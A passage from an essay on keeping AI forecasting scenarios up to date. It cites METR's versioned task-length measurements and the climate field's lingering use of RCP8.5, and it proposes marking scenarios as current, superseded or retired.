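A rerun like this is much easier with a computer model than with people. Few respondents to the long survey by Karger and colleagues would want to repeat it every January. The maintainer could instead pay a few modelling teams to run each new version alongside the previous one and publish the differences. It should also keep answering questions about an old version for at least a couple of years, since studies that use it will still be coming out.

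METR already does some of this. Its page of task-length measurements offers versions 1.0 and 1.1 side by side, links to the raw data and has a dated list of updates, including the correction of a statistical mistake on 3 March 2026. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* notes that the estimate for the model Claude Opus 4.6 is now about 12 hours, down from the 14.5 hours first reported. A reader who finds both numbers in different articles can see from the list that METR has changed its analysis since the first.

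### Retiring a scenario

Old versions have to stay available so that people can check the studies that used them, but people may then keep using them for new work. Climate research has had this problem with RCP8.5, its highest concentration pathway. Critics were questioning its plausibility by 2017, yet it remained one of the most widely used pathways, and the IPCC's 2021 report still used its successor, SSP5-8.5. Van Vuuren and colleagues now consider emissions that high implausible, because renewable energy has become cheaper, governments have adopted climate policies and recent emissions have grown less than in the pathway.

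RCP8.5 was reasonable when it was created, because nobody could be sure that those changes would happen. It is still useful for some purposes, such as testing how a climate model behaves under extreme warming. But readers may mistake the results of a study based on it for a forecast under present policies.

An outdated AI scenario is more likely to understate what AI can do than to overstate it. A hospital that used the Progress Stalls scenario to plan for 2030 would be preparing for software agents weaker than those it could already buy in 2026. The scenario would still seem credible because it came from the OECD and the International AI Safety Report had repeated it.

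The maintainer should mark each scenario as current, superseded or retired. A superseded scenario has a newer version but remains plausible, while a retired one no longer fits the evidence. The notice for a retired scenario should give the date, the reason and the replacement. Journals could ask anyone who still uses the scenario to explain why. The notice should also be inside the data file, because researchers pass files on to colleagues who never see the website.
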